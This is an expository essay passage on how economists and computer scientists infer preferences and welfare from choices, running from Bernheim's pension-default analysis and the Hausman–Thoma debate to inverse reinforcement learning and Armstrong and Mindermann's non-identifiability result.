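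The main lesson they tested greatly improved people's understanding of compound interest, and people reported using what they had learned. It also shifted their valuations of the investments in the direction that would correct a common tendency to underestimate compounding. Yet it did not increase their welfare by this measure, because their behaviour had responded only to the motivational parts of the lesson and so their valuations changed indiscriminately. Someone who looked only at test scores, or at whether people valued the investments more highly, would have called the lesson a success.

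### The welfare effects of pension defaults

Economists disagree about why a pension plan's default contribution rate has so much influence on what employees contribute. Employees may be procrastinating, not paying attention, or treating the default as a target. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, compared the welfare effects of different defaults under several such explanations and under different assumptions about which choices count as evidence of welfare.

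Employees in their analysis acted as if opting out of the default were extremely costly. If that cost is real, a default that makes many people opt out could do a lot of harm, but most of the cost is imaginary if it is only a sign of procrastination. The welfare results depended surprisingly little on which explanation is right, because only employees who opt out incur the cost, and they tend to be those who act as if it is low.

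In a hypothetical firm of 100 employees, 90 keep the default and act as if opting out would cost them $2,000 each. The other 10 opt out and act as if it costs them $100 each. The average cost is $1,810, but only the 10 who opt out incur any. Counting their cost in full, rather than ignoring it, therefore reduces total welfare by $1,000, or $10 per employee.

Bernheim and colleagues found reasonably robust arguments for setting the default contribution rate either at the highest rate the employer matches or at zero, although their results varied with how they explained the default's influence. The range of uncertainty was small for these pension plans, but P* does not guarantee a small range elsewhere.

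### Which choices to count

A single odd choice can leave a comparison undecided. If Norman once orders soup when he could have had a salad, he no longer unambiguously chooses salad over soup. Adding situations to the domain can therefore remove conclusions but never add any, whereas more evidence normally makes an estimate more precise.

Bernheim and Rangel give an example loosely based on an experiment with jam. A man takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. He may be overwhelmed by the number of jars, or taking nothing may be best for him. P* does not rank strawberry jam above or below taking nothing. Bernheim considers this intellectually honest, and it is better than false precision. But an employer has to set some default, and P* is least helpful when the frame most affects what people choose.

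To reach more conclusions, economists have to exclude some choices from the domain, and they can't determine which ones from a person's choices alone. Suppose a woman would order a salad for tomorrow's lunch if she chose today, but a hamburger if she chose at lunchtime. An economist could ask her today which of these choices to respect. But she would be answering in advance, as she was when she chose the salad, and the economist is trying to find out whether her view in advance is better than her view at lunchtime. Asking her whether to respect that answer raises the same question again.

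Bernheim and Rangel therefore use the kind of evidence that Gul and Pesendorfer had called irrelevant. In one example, a man chooses x when the options are described aloud, and y when part of the description is written. If the room was dark, or a brain scan shows that he has trouble processing what he sees, they would rely on his choice of x. This uses facts beyond his choices, but doesn't require anyone else to judge whether x is good for him. The method is less neutral for young children and people with dementia, because it would exclude most of their choices. Bernheim and Rangel suggest replacing the missing choices with those of similar people whose judgment is sound, and they accept that this is paternalism.

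Even for competent adults, conclusions about welfare depend heavily on how much evidence of misunderstanding an economist requires. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when the posted price includes sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till. They treated the purchases made without the tax on the label as mistakes. Bernheim objects that nobody had established that the shoppers misunderstood the price, since a survey had shown that they knew about the tax. Seeing the tax on the label may have made them think about other things, such as giving money to the government. His standard would leave the harm from unposted taxes uncertain, while a less demanding one would give a definite figure, and economists can't tell from the shoppers' choices which standard to use.

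Removing misunderstandings also does not separate choices people make for their own benefit from those they make for other reasons. Suppose Sen's donor, who gives to a campaign against torture on principle, would do so in every frame, knowing exactly how much she would have enjoyed the dinner she gives up. She then unambiguously chooses the donation over the dinner, so by Bernheim's standard the donation is better for her. That conclusion depends on his premise that people try to benefit themselves when they choose, which is not true of her.

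## Hausman and his critics on what preferences are, from 2000

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued since 2000 that economists don't and couldn't work with a notion of preference as only a pattern in what someone chooses. Under that notion, Sen's donor prefers giving to dining simply because she gives, whatever she had in mind. Gul and Pesendorfer held roughly this view, writing that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. In *Revealed-Preference Theory*, a chapter of his book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Hausman (2011) accuses them of misdescribing economics. He largely accepts how economists explain and predict choices but objects to how some of them describe that work.

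Hausman traces that account to a misunderstanding. Economists rightly wanted theories that evidence could contradict, and some concluded that a theory must not refer to anything unobservable. That doesn't follow, since physicists test theories about electrons, which nobody can see directly.

### Total subjective comparative evaluations

Hausman defines preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations. He uses "evaluation" to mean only a ranking that influences what a person does. A preference in this sense can rest on a whim, and the person might give it up after a minute's reflection, even though the word "evaluation" suggests careful thought.

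The word "comparative" distinguishes preferences from wants. A shopper can want both a salad and a sandwich, but she has a preference between them only if she ranks one against the other.

"Subjective" means that a person ranks the options as she understands them, including what she thinks they will lead to. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that she preferred drinking some wine to abstaining but did not prefer to poison herself, although she did both in a single act.

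The word "total" matters most for welfare. A total ranking covers everything that affects a person's choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. Hausman contrasts it with partial rankings, such as Jill's ranking of options by how much she would enjoy them, or by how much they would benefit her uncle. In ordinary speech, someone might say "I'd prefer to stay in, but I promised to go", which leaves the promise out of the preference. In Hausman's sense she prefers to go, because the promise affects her total ranking.

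He bases this definition on what economists need preferences to do. Textbooks usually state two axioms, completeness and transitivity. Hausman thinks economists rely on three more:

- A person's ranking of two options does not depend on the context or on what else is available.
- Her ranking stays largely the same over the period that the economist is studying.
- Her ranking determines her choice, so she never takes one option while knowing of another available option that she prefers.

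The last axiom could not hold if preferences left out promises, because a promise could then lead someone to choose an option she ranked lower. So the rankings economists use must be total. Hausman doesn't believe anyone's preferences satisfy all five axioms. He regards the axioms as approximations that work in limited settings, such as a buyer's choice among the few cars on her shortlist.

### Three arguments against identifying preference with choice

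Hausman's first argument concerns belief. Suppose a diner named Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An observer who equated her choice with her preference would conclude that she likes wasabi by the spoonful, and would predict her next meal badly. Norma's boxes of fruit raised the same problem for an observer who wants to know what she likes. Hausman goes further and concludes that a preference and a choice can't be the same thing, because the same preference leads to different choices when beliefs differ, and different preferences can lead to the same choice.

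The theory of consumer demand makes it easy to overlook that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, because it assumes that shoppers know what they are buying. Models of choice under uncertainty represent preferences with a utility function and beliefs with probabilities, and the utility function alone doesn't determine what a person will do.

His second argument is that game theory requires preferences over outcomes that nobody can choose between. Suppose Ann and Ben are going out to dinner. Ann picks the district, and Ben then picks the restaurant.

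| Ann picks | Ben can then pick |
|---|---|
| The harbour | Fish or pizza |
| The station | Curry or noodles |

Ann likes fish best, then curry, then noodles, and pizza least. She thinks Ben would pick pizza at the harbour and curry at the station, so she picks the station. If she thought he would pick fish at the harbour, she would pick the harbour. To predict her choice, a game theorist needs Ann's ranking of all four meals, although the game never lets her choose between any two of them. Ann also has to consider what Ben would have picked at the harbour, which he never reveals because they don't go there.

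The obvious reply is that Ann would choose fish over pizza if offered both. Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice is a prediction rather than a choice, and that it is true because of Ann's current disposition to take the fish if she believed she could have either. Because this disposition works through her beliefs, he considers it a mental state, and it is what he means by a preference.

The third argument is that preferences could no longer explain choices. If "she preferred the salad" only means "she chose the salad", then saying that she chose it because she preferred it gives no reason for her choice. Economists avoid this by linking preferences over actions to preferences over their consequences. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of Franz, who leaves his office for a café because he would like a coffee and believes that the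 café has some and the office doesn't. This explanation is informative because it implies that he would have stayed if he had known of a coffee machine down the corridor.

### The case for a behavioural view

The most developed defence of the view that preferences are choices is *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who also criticised the search for latent preferences. Thoma accepts that economists have to refer to beliefs, but only to describe the options. The description of an option must fit what the person believes about it, and must include any feature that would change her choice if she believed it were present or absent. On this account, Sam chose between a spoonful of avocado and no avocado, so her choice is no evidence that she likes wasabi. An economist can still treat her preference as her choice between those two options.

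This concession doesn't commit Thoma to a general theory that minds are nothing but behaviour. She keeps preference behavioural because people choose in so many different ways. They act from habit, impulse, duty or long deliberation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. Demand theory also fits some choices by rats and pigeons. Economists can apply one theory to all these cases if they make no assumptions about what causes the choices, but requiring a particular state of mind may exclude some of them.

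Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, also attacks the claim that mental preferences explain more. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both were available on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain this by saying that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day.

An economist who listed her options as "coffee" and "tea" would find her choices inconsistent unless she was indifferent between them. She was not indifferent, because she would have gone to some trouble to get the drink she chose each day. So the economist has to describe the options more specifically, as something like "coffee before an important meeting" and "tea on a quiet day". To cover other mornings, the descriptions may also have to mention how good the tea is, whether the milk is running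 out, and whether she is trying to impress a guest who drinks tea.

Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to options described in such detail. On a quiet morning she simply likes coffee, without comparing coffee on quiet days with tea on busy ones. The flatmate's explanation depends on two simpler attitudes, a liking for the taste and a wish to stay calm, and neither appears in the economist's model. The model can help someone work out those attitudes by showing which circumstances affect her choice, but it can do this equally well if its "preferences" are only choices. Treating them as mental states therefore commits the economist to doubtful claims about her mind and explains nothing more.

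In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) answers the charge that choices can't explain themselves. She argues that the charge assumes a mistaken view of explanation, and recommends the view that we explain things by unifying them. A choice that looks arbitrary on its own makes sense when it fits the same ranking as hundreds of others. Thoma quotes an early version of this idea from Ian Little, who imagined someone objecting that a map of market behaviour drawn only from that behaviour couldn't explain it, and replied, "The terrain of England really is explained by a map of England."

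Samuelson's single revenue function for a firm with 99 inputs is progress of this kind, even if it doesn't describe what anyone at the firm was thinking.

### Replies to the behavioural view

In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) argues that none of this rescues the view that preferences are choices. He accepts the theory's mathematical tools and objects only to this interpretation of them and to the rule that economists should use only choices as evidence.

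Beck asks why some of Sam's beliefs about the spoonful belong in its description and others don't. Sam believes that it is avocado and that it is on a white plate. By Thoma's rule, the avocado goes in and the plate stays out, because only the avocado affects what she chooses. But the natural explanation is that Sam cares about what she eats and not about the plate. Beck concludes that Thoma's rule relies on facts about what motivates a person, under a different name. Thoma could reply that an observer can discover which features matter by varying them, without asking why they matter. That fairly describes a good experiment, but Beck's point is that an economist openly looking for Sam's preferences would run the same one, so the rule gives Thoma no advantage over that economist.

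Hausman also objects to the descriptions themselves. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Vincent eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony likes Vesuvio better but eats at Bella Napoli because he wrongly thinks Vesuvio is closed. On Thoma's account, the two men have made different choices, since Vincent passed up Vesuvio while Tony didn't think it was an option. An observer can't see this difference in their behaviour. To find out what Tony believes, an economist will usually have to assume something about what he wants. Similarly, a woman's umbrella suggests that she expects rain only if she would rather stay dry.

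Beck argues that economists can keep the box sealed and still treat preferences as mental. According to functionalism, a long-standing view in the philosophy of mind, a state is mental because of the role it plays in causing other states and behaviour, whatever it is made of. An economist can then say that some state of the tea drinker ranks her options and leads to her choices, without saying how it works. This state could be the whole process that makes her choose coffee on quiet days and tea on busy ones, and need not be a conscious opinion about tea on busy mornings.

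Beck uses the same example to show what the mental interpretation adds. Suppose an economist sees her only on quiet days and assigns her a utility function that always puts coffee above tea. The function fits everything he has seen, but it is wrong about what produces her choices, because it implies that she would drink coffee before a meeting too. A behavioural theorist who counts hypothetical choices can also say that the function is wrong, so the example works best against one who counts only actual choices. But the theorist who counts hypothetical choices still has to explain what makes them true, which leads back to Hausman's argument about dispositions.

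Economists also use preferences to make claims about causes. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea. The standard theory of choice under risk then implies that she also prefers a coin toss that pays coffee on heads and nothing on tails to one that pays tea on heads and nothing on tails. In symbols, with C for coffee, T for tea, N for nothing and p for the chance of heads:

C ≽ T exactly when pC + (1 − p)N ≽ pT + (1 − p)N.

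The sign ≽ means "is at least as good, in her ranking, as". Hausman takes the axiom to mean that her preference between the drinks determines her preference between the coin tosses. If preferences are choices, her choice between the drinks would have to cause her choice between the coin tosses. Beck tests this by imagining a change to the first choice and nothing else. If someone switched the cups so that the woman picked up the tea, she would still pick the coin toss for coffee, because whatever made her reach for coffee would not have changed. To change both choices, we would have to change something that causes both.

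A defender could instead say that the circumstances cause the choice, and that a preference is a rule connecting the two. Beck grants that this sometimes works, but he thinks it makes ordinary evidence hard to understand. In another of Guala's examples, neither Tony nor Vince gives money for a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that there will be no fair, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret is good evidence that he would contribute if others did, and the reason is obvious if his regret and his choice both come from what he wants. A theorist who studies only circumstances and choices could discover the connection by watching what happens when other neighbours start to give, but could not readily explain why the regret was evidence.

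These replies do not refute Vredenburgh's main idea, since unifying many choices is surely one way to explain them. But her opponents have the better case that it is not enough. An economist advising the neighbourhood wants to know what would happen if Tony came to expect more from his neighbours. A summary of past refusals would not show this, because it would be the same for Tony and Vince.

### Preferences as real states of mind

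Franz Dietrich and Christian List think the behavioural view confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, economists might use only choices as evidence and still be studying something that the choices reveal, as the word "revealed" suggests.

Dietrich and List argue for the reality of preferences in three steps:

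1. The best theories of economic decisions contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In any normal science, researchers provisionally accept that whatever their best theories require is real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Dietrich and List conclude that economists should provisionally accept preferences and beliefs as real. They define a preference's role as motivating action, and they think anything that plays this role is probably a mental state. They add that economists can accept mental states without studying the brain, because a theory about what people want can be correct at the psychological level.

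The first step needs more support than the other two. Like Samuelson's rule about the path of light, a utility function fitted to grocery receipts may describe the purchases without representing anyone's motives. Franz's trip to the café is a stronger case because his wish for coffee and his belief about the office each make a separate difference to what he does, and he could tell us about both. The argument is therefore more convincing for models that separate wants from beliefs than for a demand function.

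### Hausman's answers to Angner and Thoma

Critics who agree that preferences are not choices have also attacked Hausman's definition. The philosopher Erik Angner objects that people don't form preferences by weighing every consideration against every other, and that economists have never assumed they do. Hausman accepts that some of his wording encouraged this reading. He had written that a complete and consistent ranking of everything would be "a remarkable intellectual achievement", but he meant that nobody has one. In his view, economists idealise when they attribute such rankings to people, and they need no theory of how people would produce them. Angner also observes that leading postwar economists refused to connect preferences with anything subjective. Hausman agrees that they did, but thinks they were wrong about their own subject.

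He gives Thoma a similar answer. Nobody has attitudes to options described in every detail, but nobody chooses between such options either. Thoma simply drank coffee one day and tea the next. An economist who described her options by whether she had a meeting would still be surprised when she drank tea on a quiet day because she had a sore throat. Preferences that never vary with context are an idealisation whether we take them to be attitudes or choices, so economists should describe options only in as much detail as the problem requires.

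Guala argued that committees, animals and robots can have preferences, in the sense of dispositions to choose that depend on what they take to be true. Hausman now accepts this and applies his mental-state account of preferences only to human beings.

The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Thoma's account includes beliefs and hypothetical choices, and Hausman admits that the rankings in economic models are partly fictions. Their remaining disagreement affects what counts as evidence, since Tony's regret is directly relevant if preferences are states of mind. It matters less for welfare, because neither view makes a preference a ranking of what is good for the person. Thoma takes a preference to be a fact about what someone does or would do, while Hausman takes it to be a ranking by everything that moves her, including her promises and her politics.

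### Caring who controls the Senate

Hausman illustrates this with a voter named Abigail, who prefers that the Republicans regain a majority in the US Senate. She is also convinced, correctly, that control of the Senate will not affect her own interests. Her preference and her belief are consistent. She could even believe that a Democratic majority would be better for her and still prefer a Republican one.

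If the Republicans win, Abigail's preference is satisfied in the sense that the world turns out as she wanted, but she correctly judges that her life goes no better as a result. Hausman therefore denies that satisfying a preference in itself makes someone better off. Economists who accept that preferences are total rankings can't avoid cases like Abigail's, because such rankings also reflect concerns that have nothing to do with the chooser's own life.

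Many philosophers would reply that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, a view that *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports. This handles the case of Gertrude, who would have put down the cup if she had known what was in it, but not that of Abigail, who already has the relevant facts. A defender of the view would have to exclude Abigail's preference because of what it is about, and an economist who sees only her vote can't tell when to exclude a preference for that reason.

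### When a choice is evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, propose that economists treat preferences as evidence of welfare instead of identifying the two. A barometer is good evidence of the weather although weather doesn't consist in barometer readings, and we trust it less when we know it is broken. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out three conditions under which choices can serve as evidence in this way:

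1. People have true beliefs about their options.
2. They are competent judges of what is good for them.
3. They choose with the aim of benefiting themselves.

Hersch uses the example of a drink that contains arsenic to show how each can fail. A woman may drink it because she doesn't know what arsenic is. She may know, but be in such distress that she wrongly judges death to be good for her. Or she may know that it will kill her and judge correctly that this is bad for her, but drink it because nothing else will convince the authorities that millions of people have the same poison in their water supply.

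Bernheim's premises largely overlap with Hausman and McPherson's conditions, but he uses them to support a general standard of welfare. Hausman and McPherson's conditions have to be checked case by case, and a choice that meets them is still only evidence of welfare.

Buying lunch usually meets all three conditions. A shopper can see the salad, has eaten many like it, and will know within the hour whether she enjoyed it. Most people buy their own lunch to please themselves, but a shopper who avoids the sandwich for the sake of animals is an exception. Even an ordinary choice of lunch is stronger evidence about pleasure than about health, since the effects of salt on the arteries take decades to appear.

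Choosing a pension usually meets the third condition, since people save mainly for their own old age or their family's. It often fails the other two. Many employees misunderstand the plans, and by the time they learn whether they saved enough, they can't choose again. Hausman adds that many of them have no fixed preference about pension plans beforehand. They form one when asked, and it might have been different with a different default. In that case they may think themselves better off whichever way the default steers them, so their approval can't show which default is better.

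Voting has the reverse problem, because many voters understand the candidates reasonably well but may be voting for the sake of justice, loyalty or their country. One vote also rarely decides an election, so a voter gives up almost nothing by voting on principle, even when the other candidate's policies would save her thousands of dollars. Her vote reveals at best which result she prefers, and Abigail's case shows that this may have little to do with her welfare. Her payslip would be better evidence than her vote of whether a tax law benefits her.

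### Whether economists need a theory of welfare first

An economist seems to need to know what is good for people before he can check whether they judge it competently, but if he already knows, he has no need to infer it from their choices. Hausman agrees that economists need some idea of what is good for people, but says they "do not have to wait for a satisfactory philosophical theory of welfare". They can start from platitudes that people accept whatever theory they hold, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Similarly, people could tell a good thermometer from a broken one by trying both in ice and in boiling water long before anyone had a correct theory of heat.

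In the second half, Hersch asks why economists should study choices if platitudes already show what is good for people, and suggests an answer on Hausman's behalf. Platitudes settle only the easy cases. They can't determine, for example, whether children would be better off in cotton or polyester school uniforms. But the easy cases show the kinds of situation in which people choose well. If parents choose sensibly when they buy other clothes, an economist has some reason to trust their choice of uniform.

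Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that treating preferences as evidence doesn't yet fully solve the problem. Hersch objects that platitudes support other measures just as well. By the same standard, surveys of life satisfaction, diaries of how people felt during the day, and figures on life expectancy are also evidence of welfare. When these measures disagree with people's choices about a policy, Hausman's account gives no reason to side with the choices.

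The conditions do help with some disagreements. If employees choose a pension plan they don't understand, an economist has a specific reason to give their choice less weight than other evidence. The conditions help much less with the colostomy patients, whose reported happiness conflicts with what they would pay to reverse the operation. These patients know their condition from daily experience and are trying to benefit themselves, but the conflict leaves it unclear whether they judge well. The platitude that illness makes life worse doesn't resolve this, because it doesn't specify how much worse.

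Hausman's policy proposal is more modest than a measure of welfare. He would have governments rely on rules of thumb about prudent choices, such as saving for retirement and eating healthier food, and make those choices easier without forcing anyone. A cafeteria that puts the fruit in front will do little harm and probably some good, though nobody can say which customers will benefit. Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, observes that by equating welfare with satisfied preferences, economists could let each person determine what makes her better off. His proposal gives up this advantage, which economists had valued, because an official who follows a rule of thumb has to decide part of that question himself. People who disagree with his answer can reasonably ask him to defend it.

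## Inverse reinforcement learning, from 1998

Computer scientists came to infer preferences from choices through work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as high a score as possible. For chess, the designer can award 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and programs trained on that score now beat every human player. A score for driving considerately or running a household is much harder to write down. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means observing how someone behaves and working out what score she acts as if she were maximising.

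### States, actions and rewards

Both problems use a Markov decision process, which models someone who acts repeatedly in a changing situation. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of reaching each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward tomorrow counts compared with the same reward today. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

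Suppose that each evening Rosa is either rested or tired, and either goes out or stays in. If she goes out she will be tired the next evening, and if she stays in she will be rested. Her discount factor is one half, and these are her rewards:

| | Going out | Staying in |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 4 | 1 |
| Tired | 0 | 1 |

Her best policy is to go out when rested and stay in when tired. To check this, let V be the total discounted reward she can expect from each state if she follows it:

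V(rested) = 4 + ½V(tired)

V(tired) = 1 + ½V(rested)

The solution is V(rested) = 6 and V(tired) = 4. If she stayed in when rested, she would get 1 + ½ × 6 = 4. If she went out when tired, she would get 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. Both are lower, so she can't do better by departing from the policy.

In the inverse problem, an observer knows everything except the four rewards and has to infer them from what Rosa does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. That set always includes the function that gives zero for everything. If every reward is zero, Rosa's policy earns as much as any other, including going out every night until she collapses. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction for non-specialists, calls such solutions "just silly", but they fit the behaviour perfectly.

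Economists rule out the equivalent utility function by assuming that shoppers prefer more goods to fewer, which is reasonable for bread and milk. That assumption does not apply to Rosa's choice between an evening out and an evening in, because neither is a larger amount of the same good.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust (2026) report the main objection in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences. The method assumes that the observed policy is clearly better than the alternatives, but people are inconsistent, and the observer's list of what matters to them is bound to be incomplete.

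Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the person is maximising something. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses Afriat's theorem to test this first. His main application is a hostile radar that adapts its signal to its target. A drone varies its movements, much as an economist would like to vary prices, and records how the radar responds. If the responses satisfy GARP, some utility function explains them, and the method returns a set of such functions. A single estimate wouldn't show that other functions also fit the data, but anyone who uses the set still has to choose among them.

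### The logistic choice rule

Suppose Rosa stays in on most of her tired evenings but not all. No policy of always taking the best action fits this, so researchers need a rule that allows for variation. The usual one is logistic. If options A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

chance of choosing A = 1/(1 + exp(−b(r_A − r_B))).

The number b measures how closely her choices follow her rewards. If b is zero she chooses at random, and if b is very large she almost always takes the option with the higher reward.

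If she chooses A 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. The rule therefore requires b(r_A − r_B) to be about 1, which is possible in many ways:

| b | Which option is better for her, by the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, by 1 |
| 2 | A, by 0.5 |
| −1 | B, by 1 |

If b stays the same in all of Rosa's choices, the difference between the top two rows only changes the units. But it matters when an official compares two people. If both choose A 73% of the time, but one has a b of 1 and the other a b of 2, then A is worth twice as much to the first as to the second, and their choices between A and B would not show this. In the bottom row, Rosa tends to choose whatever is worse for her. Hardly anyone would take this seriously, but it fits the 73% as well as the other rows do, so ruling it out requires something besides her choices.

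Economists had used the rule long before computer scientists did. In Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices, each option is worth its reward plus a random amount that only the chooser knows, and she always takes the option with the highest total. If the hidden amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, her choices look to an observer exactly as the logistic rule predicts. In 1987 John Rust extended the model to sequences of choices, which economists call dynamic discrete choice. The rule then compares actions by their immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state each leads to.

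The computer scientists Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a machine to learn a task from demonstrations. Many policies would match what a demonstrator achieved on average, so their method selects the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities, to avoid assuming anything about the demonstrator's behaviour beyond what the data require. The solution is again the logistic rule. According to Rawat and Rust, an application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in trips held back for testing. By 2022 a later version of the method was the most popular form of IRL, according to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

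Rawat and Rust show that the two fields' models are mathematically almost identical, but the fields explain variation in a person's behaviour differently. Economists assume that Rosa has a reason each time she picks B, but that the observer can't see it. Under the entropy approach, she acts as if she valued unpredictability for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust can't see why anyone would. Another method, Bayesian IRL, treats her less frequent choices as errors. For a single choice between two options, all three accounts predict the same percentages, so data on such choices can't show which is right. But the accounts have very different implications for anyone choosing on Rosa's behalf.

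### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Assume now that Rosa makes no mistakes and that the observer knows b. Her behaviour still doesn't determine her rewards. Compare the original table with this one:

| | Going out | Staying in |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 6 | 1 |
| Tired | −2 | −3 |

Rosa's best policy is the same as before. V(rested) is 6 and V(tired) is now 0. When she is tired, staying in gives −3 + ½ × 6 = 0, while going out gives −2 + ½ × 0 = −2. But her reasons are different. When tired, she enjoys a quiet evening more than a party under the original rewards, but under the altered ones she would enjoy the party more and stays in only so that she will be rested tomorrow.

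The altered table comes from a general recipe. Take any function h that gives a number to each state, and define

new reward = old reward + β × (average h of the next state) − h(current state).

Here h is 4 when Rosa is tired and 0 when she is rested. Andrew Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that a change of this form never alters the best policy. It doesn't alter the percentages under the logistic rule either, because it shifts the total value of both actions in a state by the same amount.

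The two tables lead to different predictions once her circumstances change. Suppose Rosa's employer lets her start work late, so that she will be rested tomorrow whatever she does tonight. If she is tired this evening, the original rewards imply that she will stay in, and the altered ones imply that she will go out. Her choice would give an observer evidence about which table is right, which no number of evenings under the old arrangement could provide.

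Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove a general result of this kind in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If a person follows the maximum entropy rule in two environments that differ enough, her behaviour in both determines her rewards up to a constant added to every reward. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a condition for "enough" that a computer can check from the transition probabilities and discount factors. Rosa's two working arrangements meet this condition, as do some pairs of people who have the same rewards and environment but differ in patience.

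Rolland and colleagues also describe a common case in which no number of people or environments is enough. It arises whenever something changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does. Rosa might be far happier on sunny days than on wet ones. Since she can't affect the weather, a reward function that includes this extra happiness predicts the same behaviour as one that leaves it out. McFadden's example of a quiet street that improved a woman's sleep without changing what she bought raised the same difficulty for economists. A government that wants to know how much noise or bad weather harms people can't ignore this difficulty, though an observer who only wants to predict Rosa's evenings can.

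Economists more often deal with the problem by assuming the reward of one action in every state and working out the other rewards from there. Rawat and Rust cite a study of people who read serial fiction online, in which the reward for giving up on a story is set to zero. They stress that such an assumption is "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still fail in new conditions. A self-driving car whose designers inferred its rewards from city traffic might drive well in cities but badly on country roads.

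### Separating what people want from how well they pursue it

All these results assume that the observer knows how a person's behaviour follows from her rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's rewards into a policy, including her biases and oversights. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. They suppose that a machine has her complete policy π, and so can predict what she would do in every possible situation, and ask whether it can recover p and R.

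The machine can't infer her reward function from her policy π alone, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this result with an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the machine adopts on her behalf, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because the machine could already predict what she would do in all of them.

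This alone is not very worrying. Scientists can always fit data with absurd theories, and they usually deal with this by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and list three absurd pairs that are very simple by this measure:

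| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does what Rosa does, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Rosa does, 0 for anything else |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Rosa does, 0 for anything else |

Applying the planner to the rewards in any compatible pair generates Rosa's policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. A program for each of the absurd pairs needs only a few more lines than that, so they are about as simple as any compatible pair could be.

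In the middle row of the table, Rosa is perfectly rational because whatever she does counts as what she wants. Some economists have defended a similar view. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, whatever she would choose counts as better for her.

If (p, R) is the correct account of Rosa, a more troublesome pair can be made by reversing every reward and using a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever rewards it receives. The two reversals cancel, so this pair predicts the same behaviour, and its program is only a couple of minus signs longer. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish what Rosa wants from the exact opposite. This extends the bottom row of the 73% table, where b is −1, to everything she does.

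Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones. A correct account would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. These are good reasons to expect a long program, but they don't prove that it must be longer than the program for the policy. The argument about reversed rewards works however simple the correct pair is. It does require a programming language in which reversing a sign is easy, as it is in any ordinary language.

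To choose between compatible pairs, a machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern a person's rewards or her planner and cannot be established by observing her behaviour. A modest example is the assumption that b is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this need to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. People judge one another's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Kőszegi and Rabin similarly concluded that an observer could identify the woman's mistake from her bets on coin flips only by assuming that she wanted money.

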